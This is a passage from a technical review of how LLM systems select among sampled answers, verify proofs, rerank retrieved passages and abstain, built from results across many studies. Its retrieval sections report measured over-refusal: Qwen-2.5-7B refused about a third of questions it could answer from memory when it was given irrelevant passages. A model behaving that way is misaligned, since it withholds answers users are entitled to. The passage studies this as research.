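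*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reanalyses samples released by Brown and colleagues, including 10,000 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. Candidate recall, the share of problems with a correct answer among the samples, reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. Even on the 44 problems that the model almost never solved, a pool of thousands of samples usually contains a correct answer, but that answer gets only a handful of votes while incorrect answers get thousands.

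*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why the recall and voting curves separate. Recall requires only that the model can produce the right answer, while voting also requires that answer to be the model's most common one. More samples make voting more likely to select the most common answer, which doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

The split between omissions and selection errors therefore depends on the size of the pool. With ten samples per problem, recall was 61%. If voting accuracy was already near 43%, about 39% of problems were omissions and 18% were selection errors. In the largest pools, the figures were about 2% and 55%. Most of the errors had shifted from omissions to selection errors, but users would have received wrong answers just as often. A low omission rate measured with thousands of samples is weak evidence of a low rate in a product that draws ten.

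The paper also tests eight language models as judges of answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls raised these rates to 96% and 53% but hardly changed the accuracy of the returned answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Judges evidently share more of their mistakes in some subjects than in others.

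Stroebl and colleagues had also found that tests pass a larger share of the wrong programs written by more capable models. The newer analysis confirms this. On one set of programming problems, the original tests passed 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. In that analysis, the problem with reward models lay in the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models more often than from the weaker one. When the threshold was reset so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did. The verifier's threshold therefore needs recalibrating when the generator is upgraded.

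### Omissions and selection errors in newer systems

The Llama models in these pools date from 2024. Results from several studies can be used to split the errors of more recent systems in the same way, but the proportions of the two kinds vary widely.

- Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, sampled eight solutions from GPT-5.2 to each of 93 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. A smaller model compared the solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament.
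- Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied discussions of olympiad problems among three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model. In each round, every copy proposes an answer, and the one that states the highest confidence speaks next.
- *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3.5-27B to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about long videos.
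- *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) had GPT-4o translate logic puzzles into formal language 20 times each, discarded some translations and took a vote among the rest.
- *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) asked Gemini Flash for several stances that a particular person might take, with a probability for each.

| System | Correct | Omission | Selection error |
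|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, competition maths, tournament | 42% | 57% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, olympiad maths, highest confidence | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, video questions, majority vote | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, logic puzzles, vote after pruning | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| Gemini Flash, a person's stance, highest probability | 25% | 27% | 48% |

The figures for gpt-oss-120b are percentages of discussion rounds, because one problem can take several rounds. For the logic puzzles, an omission means no correct translation survived the pruning.

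On the GPT-5.2 problems, a perfect scorer would have gained about one percentage point. The tournament also cannot report that all eight solutions are wrong. A judge can express no preference, but if every judge does, one of the two solutions advances at random. On 57% of the problems, the tournament therefore had to pick a wrong solution. Newer models would probably omit the right answer less often on these problems, but when they did, a tournament would still pick a wrong solution.

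The stance predictions fail for the opposite reason. Gemini Flash produced nearly four different stances per person. When the right stance was among them, its top choice was right 34.8% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Asking for varied candidates instead of a single answer more than doubled recall, but accuracy fell. A method that chooses by agreement picked the right stance 81% of the time when it was available, but recall was only 33.8%, so its overall accuracy was about 27%, close to that of the varied lists.

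Drawing more samples can recover some missing answers but not others. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates answers that a generator would produce with more tries from "blind spots", which it would never produce. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined 175 software agents and found that 26 of the 500 issues in a standard test were resolved by none of them, so even a pool of very different systems can lack a correct answer.

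### What scorers do when every candidate is wrong

A user also needs to know what the scorer does when a pool contains no correct candidate. Few studies report this.

*Draft-and-Prune* reports 37 puzzles on which none of GPT-4o's surviving translations was correct. On 24 of them, pruning had removed every translation, so the system could detect that it had no answer. On the other 13, only wrong translations survived, and nothing indicated that they were wrong. For GPT-4, pruning left an empty list on 19 of 35 such puzzles. These figures may overstate how well pruning detects that a correct translation is missing, since some of the empty lists could have contained one before pruning.

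*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector that can reject every candidate in a pool. Several agents write programs to answer a question about a data table, and a model inspects up to two finalists, including their code and output. If it finds none acceptable, the rejection triggers a search for new candidates, in which the agents receive criticism and try again. Of 263 pools, 204 contained a correct candidate, and the selector chose a correct one in 86.3% of those. On one benchmark, the full system raised accuracy from 39% for a single attempt to 71%. That gain combines the effects of extra candidates, selection and retries, so it doesn't measure how well the selector detects that a pool has no correct candidate.

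Jiang, Zheng and colleagues report a mean stated confidence of 79% and an accuracy of 52% across 23,391 proposed answers. Even if the model had stated 100% confidence in every correct answer, its confidence in the wrong ones must have averaged at least 56%. Rounds with both right and wrong answers were uncommon, so at least four-fifths of the wrong answers seem to come from rounds with no correct candidate. The model's average confidence was therefore probably above 50% when every candidate was wrong.

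Recalibration on problems with known answers reduced the expected calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. This worked because the calibration data included lists that omitted the right answer, so the corrected scores estimate unconditional confidence. Recalibration barely changed how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and it would need repeating for a harder set of problems.

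Another way to estimate the risk is to measure a verifier's false-accept rate on individual solutions. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, set each verifier's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, then measured the share of invalid ones it rejected. On university competition problems, a vote over repeated judgments by gpt-oss-120b rejected 38% of invalid solutions. A two-stage method, which lists possible errors and then checks whether each one is real and serious, rejected 70%. Training the second stage raised this to 90%. On research-level problems, the three methods rejected 36%, 58% and 62%.

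Even a 90% rejection rate is too low for a large pool. If eight wrong solutions each have a 90% chance of rejection, and the verifier's mistakes are independent, at least one passes 57% of the time. With a 38% rejection rate, at least one almost always passes. If only one solution in a hundred is valid, human experts would read about 65 solutions for each valid one after the vote, and about 12 after the trained method.

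Some verifiers are trained only on lists that include a correct answer. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They discarded every problem whose ten sampled solutions were all wrong or all right, because such problems contain no correct and incorrect solutions to compare. The training data therefore included no lists for which the verifier should have scored every solution low.

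Given 32 solutions to each problem from a 2025 maths competition, their verifier picked a correct one 60.8% of the time, while majority voting was right 66.6% of the time. They attribute the verifier's lower accuracy to occasional wrong solutions with very high scores, another example of the winner's curse. Adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and choosing the highest total raised accuracy to 68.8%, because a wrong answer then needed several high-scoring solutions to win.

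Published results still rarely compare winning scores from pools that contain a correct answer with those from pools that don't. This comparison is the most useful one because without it, a designer can't tell whether any threshold on the winning score would detect that the correct answer is missing.

### The Nemotron proof audit

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a detailed audit of a strict verifier. The system it describes uses three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model and scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system starts with 384 attempted proofs per problem. Two versions of the model then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks.

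The audit covered 300 proofs from 30 practice problems. These included all 25 accepted proofs and 275 others, with extra weight on difficult cases that had scored well. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) judged which proofs were correct.

| Full-mark judgments required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
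| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

Requiring 14 favorable judgments instead of all 16 let in about fifteen times as many wrong proofs. The percentages imply that the sample contained about 177 wrong proofs and 123 correct ones. The unanimous rule accepted 25 proofs, 2 of which were wrong, while the 14-judgment rule would accept about 80, of which about 30 would be wrong. Because the sample was deliberately hard, these rates compare the two rules but don't estimate how often the full system errs. The 17% of wrong proofs accepted under the 14-judgment rule is also an imprecise figure, with a 95% interval from 6.5% to 27.9%.

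One of the two wrong proofs had only a minor formal gap. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and the jury gave it zero, although all 16 judgments had given it full marks. Eight further judgments from the third version of the model also gave it full marks, so no voting rule over those judgments could have caught the error.

The high rejection rate for correct proofs does less harm than it seems to, because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if nothing better appears. Accepting an incorrect proof ends the search for that problem, so the system never generates a later proof that might have been correct.

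The competition provides a small test of the verifier on hard problems. The official graders gave full marks on all four problems for which the system had an accepted proof. On problems 3 and 6, no proof was unanimously accepted before the time limit, so the system submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which received one point each. These proofs were correctly left unaccepted, but submitting them was sensible because the contest had no penalty for wrong answers.

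The average scores were less reliable than the unanimous rule. Both the system's judges and the outside jury estimated a total of about 32 points. The official total was 30, and the whole excess came from problems 3 and 6. Since models from four companies made a similar mistake, the audit's labels may also count some wrong proofs as correct.

### Certificates that are valid but often wrong

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) examines procedures that certify a threshold with a statistical guarantee, such as "at most 10% of the solutions above this threshold are wrong". They test possible thresholds on problems with known answers. If the evidence for every threshold is too weak, they certify none and accept no solutions.

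The procedure is valid if it issues a false certificate in at most, say, 10% of repetitions with fresh calibration data. Repetitions that issue nothing count as successes. If δ is the allowed failure rate and P is the probability of issuing a certificate, then

$$P(\text{certificate is false} \mid \text{issued}) \le \frac{\delta}{P}.$$

If δ is 10% and P is 50%, up to a fifth of issued certificates could be false. If δ stays at 10% but P is 5%, all of them could be false and the procedure would still be valid.

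Balaji simulated cases where the true error rate is known. In one case, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of repetitions, and 69% of those certificates were false, so the overall failure rate was at most 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%. For the false certificates, the median true error was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms. In another case, with a better score and a looser target, the procedure issued certificates in 56% of repetitions, and only 0.3% of them were false.

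Certificates are rare because they need a lot of evidence. To certify an error rate of 10% while testing 20 thresholds, the standard method needs at least 51 accepted calibration solutions with no errors. Balaji had between 67 and 158 calibration problems for each of seven small open models. When the target was three-quarters of a model's ordinary error rate, 15 of 21 combinations of model and score produced a certificate in at most 10% of repetitions.

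Best-of-n selection weakens the guarantee further. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single solutions, then applied them to the highest-scoring of 32. He tested two models with two main scores each, one based on token probabilities and one from a probe of the model's internal activations. In the worst of these four cases, the error rate among accepted solutions rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. In two others it reached 1.12 and 1.25 times the target, and in the fourth it stayed at about 0.7. At most 5.6% of repetitions missed the target, because most repetitions accepted nothing, so a check of overall validity would not have revealed the problem.

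Calibrating on the answers selected by best-of-32 restores the guarantee, but in three of the four cases the system then accepted at most 0.5% of questions. In the fourth, the acceptance rate rose from 9% to 22% because selection had made the answers more accurate.

Whether a certificate holds also depends on how hard the questions are. When Balaji applied thresholds from grade-school maths to other tests, the error rate among accepted solutions exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new test was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. Candidate lists are also likely to omit the right answer more often on harder questions, so a certificate from easy problems is least reliable on the questions where users most need a warning.

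### Ranking within a question and abstaining across questions

A score that works well for choosing among candidates can work poorly for deciding when to abstain, because choosing requires comparing answers to the same question, while abstaining requires comparing scores across different questions.

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each proposed answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence, but it chose a correct answer in 49.9% of rounds, almost the same as the 49.7% for stated confidence. Its most informative input was the discussion round number, which helps to judge whether to trust any of the answers in a round but can't help to choose between them, because it is the same for all of them.

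*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a similar gap in software repair, where one verifier of code patches has an AUROC of 0.79 when patches for all issues are pooled, but 0.75 within an issue. The verifier's average score is higher on issues that the agent often solves, so the pooled figure overstates how well it selects among patches for the same issue. That difference between issues is useful, however, for deciding when to abstain.

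In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) addressed abstention. They sampled 16 solutions per question, weighted each vote by a quality score, and took the winning answer's share of the total as the confidence score. They used 200 labelled questions to set a confidence threshold that limits the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Answering when none of the samples is correct counts as an error, so the limit concerns unconditional accuracy.

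Abstention improves accuracy only if right answers clear the threshold more often than wrong ones. Let p be the accuracy without abstention, and let $S_c$ and $S_w$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that clear the threshold. Accuracy on the answered questions is

$$\frac{p\,S_c}{p\,S_c + (1-p)\,S_w}.$$

If 80% of answers are right before filtering, and the threshold keeps 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy among the kept answers rises to about 88%. If the threshold keeps the same percentage of right and wrong answers, accuracy doesn't change.

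On grade-school maths, their method was 90.1% accurate while abstaining on less than 5% of questions, compared with 82% for majority voting. Abstaining on 5% of questions could raise majority voting's accuracy to at most 86%, so part of the gain must come from weighting the votes. Scores from a reward model or a judge worked better than plain vote share. But weighting can't help when all 16 solutions give the same wrong answer, because that answer gets the whole vote whatever the weights.

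### Is the verifier selecting or solving?

A strong verifier may get the right answer by solving the question itself. Its success is then weak evidence that it judges candidates well, and the sampling may have been unnecessary. *Selecting or Solving?* tests for this by running each verifier with and without the candidates. The difference in accuracy is called the Selection Increment. The table shows results for three verifiers on Video-Holmes, a set of video questions on which a majority vote over eight answers was about 59% accurate.

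| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with candidates | Difference from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | −7.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +3.1 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.8 points |

Phi-3.5-Vision improved the most when choosing from the candidates, but a simple vote would have been more accurate. The candidates came from a stronger model, so even a model that selects poorly could improve by choosing from them. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it achieved only about 16% of the possible gain over voting. On another test, Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by almost eight points, but choosing from the candidates added cost and made it about one point less accurate than answering without seeing them.

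Verifiers sometimes give an answer that isn't among the candidates. Some did this in under 1% of cases, and a weak one did it in about 13%. Ordinary scoring counts such an answer if it is right, so measured accuracy can in principle exceed candidate recall. A stricter score counts a correct answer only if it was among the candidates. Under that score, and after a correction for testing several verifiers, the best result on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically significant.

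A correct answer from outside the pool helps the user because it repairs an omission. A system could also check for omissions with little extra compute by having a capable verifier generate its own answer before it is shown the candidates. If that answer isn't among them, the pool may be missing the right answer.

### Losing the right path during a search

In verifier-guided search, the scorer is often a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. Tree search uses these ratings to decide which branches to extend. There are fewer direct measurements of how often this discards the correct path than of how well the final answer is selected.

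A score for complete answers may not suit a partial one, since a correct first step doesn't yet answer the question. For their sequential Monte Carlo search, Cheng and colleagues suggest completing each partial solution several times and averaging the scores of the results, but they leave this for later work. It would take much more computation, because every pruning decision would require several full solutions.

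Moshkov and colleagues found that aggressively filtering proof attempts could discard candidates that later led to correct proofs. Their final system keeps every proof in the pool and revises up to 16 of the highest-ranked ones in each round. When they let the search on problem 6 continue after the contest, it produced a better proof in round eight, after more than eight hours. Independent mathematicians gave that proof four points out of seven, compared with one for the submitted proof.

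Adding a second generator also helped more than drawing a larger pool from the first. Doubling one model version's attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of practice problems with an accepted proof from 13 to 14. Adding 64 attempts from another version instead, for about the same number of tokens, raised it to 15. The jury's total score for the top-ranked proofs was 139 out of 210 with the doubled attempts and 159 with the mixed pool. Different generators start from different ideas, so if a scorer underrates one kind of argument, the search is less likely to lose every correct path.

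*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) evaluates the last decision in a proof search by comparing the agent's submission with a random pick from the final drafts, using only runs that produced a correct solution somewhere. This shows whether the agent chooses better than chance at the end, but not whether earlier pruning removed the correct answer. To measure that, researchers would have to save the discarded branches, complete them, and count how often they lead to a correct answer that is absent from the final drafts.

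## Retrieval tests in which the documents lack the answer

A system that searches documents can lose the answer before any text reaches its language model. The system first cuts each document into passages called chunks, then runs a retriever, a reranker and an answering model. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built such a system and tested it on questions from fields such as finance, law and medicine. They examined 377 of its wrong answers by hand and recorded the earliest stage at fault in each.

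| Earliest stage at fault | Wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 77 | A chunk about typhoons mentions "the country", so a search for the Philippines misses it |
| Retrieval | 161 | The question concerns two companies, but every top chunk is about one of them |
| Reranking | 46 | The retriever finds a defendant's sentence, but the reranker puts it below the cutoff |
| Answering model | 93 | The model mixes up facts about two defendants |

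Three-quarters of the errors began in stages before the answering model. Leung and colleagues attributed each error only to the earliest stage that failed, so the 93 errors attributed to the model exclude cases where an earlier stage failed and the model should also have noticed that the evidence was missing.

If the model misreads a passage that contains the answer, further searching won't help. If the retriever missed the passage, a search with different words might find it. If no document in the collection contains the answer, the system can only abstain or rely on the model's memory. The model can't easily distinguish a missed passage from a gap in the collection, because in both cases the passages it receives lack the answer. One question in the study was which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium. The documents lacked this information, but some irrelevant chunks mentioned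 New York, and the system answered "The New York Stock Exchange".

The success rates of successive stages multiply. Suppose the collection contains the answer to 95% of questions, the retriever finds it for 85% of those, and the reranker passes it on for 90% of the ones found. The answering model then receives the answer for 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 73% of questions. A team that measured candidate recall before reranking would report 81%.

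Leung and colleagues improved their system by cutting documents at sentence boundaries and passing more chunks to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108. According to their automatic classifier, errors from chunking, retrieval and reranking fell from 560 to 246, while errors by the answering model rose from 272 to 288. This breakdown is approximate, because the classifier agreed with human labels about which stage was at fault only 57.8% of the time.

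### Why the top passage may be irrelevant

A reranker sorts passages, so one always comes first, even if all of them are useless. In *DecisionRank*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained rerankers that process up to 100 passages together and give each one a raw score. Both parts of the training objective depend only on differences between scores, as with the reward models described earlier.

They measured calibration on pairs of passages with different relevance grades, counting a model's preference as correct if it matched the human grades. Their 8-billion-parameter models had lower calibration errors on these pairs than the much larger teacher models.

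This measure can't test whether any passage is adequate. If all hundred passages are irrelevant, they share the lowest grade and form no pairs, so the question drops out of the calculation. A pair can also count as a success when neither passage is good enough. Dinzinger and colleagues treat only passages of grade 2 or higher as relevant on one of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, but the measure still counts preferring a grade 1 passage to a grade 0 passage as correct.

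Dinzinger and colleagues designed two tests that use each passage's own probability of relevance. In one, the system keeps every passage with a probability of at least 0.5, so it can return an empty list. In the other, it adds up the probabilities to estimate how many passages are relevant. If the probabilities are calibrated and add up to 0.2, such lists contain an average of 0.2 relevant passages, and the chance that a list contains at least one is no more than 20%.

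A high total is less informative, because it can be right on average even if most lists contain no relevant passages. Suppose one list in twenty contained a hundred relevant passages and the others contained none. Scoring a hundred passages at 0.05 each would give every list a total of 5, which is the correct average. The benchmark is also a poor test of omission, because its questions often have many relevant passages. Always guessing the median number of relevant passages gives an average error of 8.6, so an estimate could be far more accurate than that and still not distinguish a list with no relevant passages from a list with one.

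A fixed cutoff also has to work on new questions. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used cutoffs to turn reranker scores into yes/no judgments, then used those judgments to compare search systems. The results depended heavily on the cutoff for RankLLaMA and monoT5, but much less for Rank1, whose scores cluster near 0 and 1. Even with clustered scores, an irrelevant passage that scores 0.99 would pass almost any cutoff.

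### Answering from memory

Unlike a system that must choose from its candidate list, a language model that reads documents can still answer from memory, so the recall identity needs a second term. Let S be the event that the documents contain enough information to answer, and C the event that the answer is correct. Then

$$P(C) = P(C \mid S)\,P(S) + P(C \mid \text{not } S)\,(1 - P(S)).$$

Candidate recall does not cap accuracy when the model can also answer from memory. The model's accuracy on questions whose documents lack the answer depends on what it remembers and on whether it still uses that knowledge when the retrieved passages are irrelevant.

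Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured this by controlling how many useful passages a model received. They used open models with about 7 billion parameters and simple factual questions, testing Qwen in Chinese and LLaMA in English. The irrelevant passages came from a search, so they resembled the question. The published rates for Qwen-2.5-7B imply these results:

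| Passages supplied | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Ten irrelevant | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Adding ten irrelevant passages reduced the share of questions the model answered correctly by 29 percentage points, but the share it answered wrongly by only 4. Zhou and colleagues call this over-refusal. The model refused 35.5% of the questions that it could usually answer from memory, compared with none when it received no passages.

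These figures give a rough estimate of how much a system could gain by detecting inadequate documents. If retrieval succeeds for 70% of questions, accuracy is 0.7 × 86% + 0.3 × 11%, or about 64%. If the system discarded inadequate passages, the model would be right on 40% of those questions instead of 11%, and overall accuracy would rise to about 72%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because obscure facts are often hard both to find and to remember.

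### How irrelevant passages affect calibration

Zhou and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each question and compared several confidence scores using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower Brier scores are better. The table shows vote share and one of their four ways of asking for confidence as a percentage.

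| Passages supplied | Vote share, English | Vote share, Chinese | Stated, English | Stated, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.445 | 0.477 |
| Ten irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.139 | 0.441 |
| One useful, nine irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.208 | 0.119 |
| One useful, nineteen irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| Five useful, five irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.242 |

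Irrelevant passages made vote share a worse confidence score, and a single useful passage made it a much better one. When the models saw only irrelevant passages, their accuracy fell on questions they knew well, and confidence didn't fall enough to match. When they saw a useful passage, they usually found it and repeated its answer, so accuracy and agreement rose together. Adding ten irrelevant passages to the useful one made little difference.

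Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy alone, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. If a model is right on a share p of questions and reports confidence p every time, it is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and about 0.05 at 95%. The low scores with a useful passage therefore mainly reflect easier questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the models tended to be underconfident when given a useful passage.

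The model's stated percentages followed a different pattern. In English, their Brier score improved when the model received ten irrelevant passages, then got worse when a useful passage replaced one of them. Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of these scores, so each row covers a different set of answers.

### Telling the model to abstain

*Sufficient Context* (2024) labels whether the documents are sufficient to infer the answer and, separately, whether each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. Together, the labels distinguish reading errors, where a model answers wrongly from sufficient documents, from failures to abstain, where it answers wrongly from insufficient ones. According to a summary in Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), the study found that strong models often answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the documents are insufficient.

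*RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether over 30 model variants, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, refuse for the right reason. Its short-answer test starts from 100 questions that all the leading models in the study answered correctly, then alters the material. The difficulty of the original questions is therefore unlikely to explain a failure to refuse. Setiawan reports that refusal accuracy stayed below 50% on questions with several documents. Models had to give a specific code for the reason they refused, so they may have declined to answer more often than this figure suggests.

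Setiawan compared missing evidence with misleading evidence. He gave five passages per question to three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In the missing condition, no passage contained the answer. In the misleading condition, he replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about "Anne Archer". The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two sets of questions.

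| Instruction or check | Evidence missing | Evidence misleading | Evidence supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 6.2% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if the passages are insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 0.0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare the answer with memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Check the passages against memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

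The models in Setiawan's study nearly always abstained when the evidence was missing, whereas the model in the study by Zhou and colleagues gave wrong answers to 53% of questions with irrelevant passages. The response format probably explains much of the difference. Setiawan required every response to state either "answer" or "abstain", so the models had a none option even when they were given no advice on abstaining.

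An instruction about whether the passages are sufficient fails when the passages are misleading, because they do contain an answer, though a wrong one. With the explicit instruction, 63% of the answers given with misleading passages repeated the planted name, and 3% were correct.

Both memory checks first have the model answer without any passages. One check abstains if the model is at least 50% confident in this remembered answer and it differs from the answer based on the passages. The other uses a separate model to look for contradictions between the remembered answer and the passages. Both checks reduced the share of misleading questions answered to about 14%, but they also rejected many good answers. The models' memory was right on only 12% of the questions in the misleading condition, so it was a poor standard for judging the passages. Larger models remember more, so the checks might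 reject fewer of their good answers.

### Does uncertainty grow as evidence disappears?

A useful confidence score should fall when the model loses evidence it needs. Van Buuren (2026) tested this in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* by asking GPT-4o mini questions about 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and shortening each paragraph in steps until nothing was left. At each step, he sampled ten short answers and calculated the share that gave the most common answer. He also calculated the entropy of the answers, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples that gave answer k. Entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they spread out.

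On 148 questions that depended on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5% without it, but the average vote share was still 52%. Van Buuren selected these questions partly because accuracy dropped and the answers varied, so the 5% is expected. Selecting for varied answers should also have lowered the vote share, which makes the 52% more striking.

Entropy followed the loss of accuracy somewhat more closely than vote share did. When half of each paragraph was left, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, and vote share explained 19%. Entropy isn't a probability of being correct, so a system would need past results to turn it into one.

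Neither measure detects a consistent mistake. Without the paragraph, GPT-4o mini expanded "AFC" as "Asian Football Confederation" in nearly every sample, although the question concerned the American Football Conference. For 95 questions, the model always answered correctly with the full paragraph and gave the same answer in almost every sample without it. That repeated answer was wrong for 41 of the 95 questions (43%).

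Van Buuren also measures the share of the original entropy that a paragraph removes. For the AFC question, the original entropy was zero, so this share is zero by definition, even though the paragraph changed the answers from wrong to right. A system that used this share to judge whether a document was helpful would discard that paragraph.

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them, are severely overconfident even when the retrieved part is incomplete. The paper's method asks the model for an answer, then asks twice more, telling it to assume that its previous answer was wrong because of poor evidence or poor use of it. Each distinct answer scores one third for each time it appears. The method improved calibration on two datasets, but it compares only the model's own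 answers. The first prompt tells the model to give its best answer even if the evidence is weak, and a wrong answer that the model gives all three times gets the maximum score.

### Training models to abstain

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B in several ways to improve its refusals. Their published rates imply these results:

| Training examples | Correct, ten irrelevant passages | Refused, ten irrelevant passages | Correct, one useful passage |
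|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11% | 36% | 86% |
| No passages, refuse if unknown | 8% | 72% | 79% |
| Irrelevant passages, refuse if unknown | 33% | 42% | 64% |
| Useful passages, always answer | 40% | 0% | 83% |

The model trained with irrelevant passages had the best overall accuracy, 62%, when every passage was irrelevant, because that measure also counts appropriate refusals. But with one useful passage, it answered only 64% of questions correctly, down from 86%. Its reported overall accuracy in that condition was 79%, which includes refusals on questions it couldn't answer from memory. A useful passage was available for those questions, so the model could have answered most of them instead of refusing. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting the refusal figures for this condition.

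Another tested rule compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to decide when to rely on memory. With only irrelevant passages, the rule cut over-refusal in the model trained on such passages from 46.2% under a plain uncertainty threshold to 17.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The drawback is that the system has to run the model both with and without the passages.

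Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some responses more than others. The model makes 32 attempts at each training question, with the same five retrieved passages each time. An answer receives the reward

$$r = 2y - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the average probability the model gave to the words it wrote. A wrong answer with 0.9 confidence earns about −1.41, while one with 0.2 confidence earns −1.02.

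The reward for abstaining depends on the other attempts at the same question. It is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2q-1)$, where q is the estimated probability that the model would be right less than half the time if it answered. If six attempts produce answers, the reward for abstaining is 0.49 when all six are wrong (q is about 0.99) and −0.49 when all six are right.

The published results for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, imply these shares of all questions:

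| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 27.5% | 36.6% | 36.0% | 42.9% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.1% | 49.5% |
| TruthRL (fixed rewards) | 33.7% | 19.4% | 46.9% | 63.5% |
| CalibraRL | 26.5% | 12.1% | 61.4% | 68.7% |

CalibraRL's rate of correct answers was 23 percentage points lower than that of a method that rewards only correct answers, but its rate of wrong answers was 38 points lower. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Compared with TruthRL, an earlier method that gives abstentions a fixed reward of zero, both rates were 7 points lower, so CalibraRL is better only if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a correct answer does good.

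CalibraRL reduced expected calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three datasets. On Natural Questions, the LLaMA model's calibration error fell from 0.318 to 0.193. These figures cover only answered questions, so part of the improvement may come from abstaining on the questions where confidence was least accurate. The benefit didn't always transfer to other kinds of questions. A model trained on trivia gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents.

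The abstention reward reflects how often attempts fail, whatever the reason, so the model learns to abstain both when the passages lack the answer and when it tends to misread them. An "I don't know" is therefore not enough to decide whether to search again.

### When the right tool is missing

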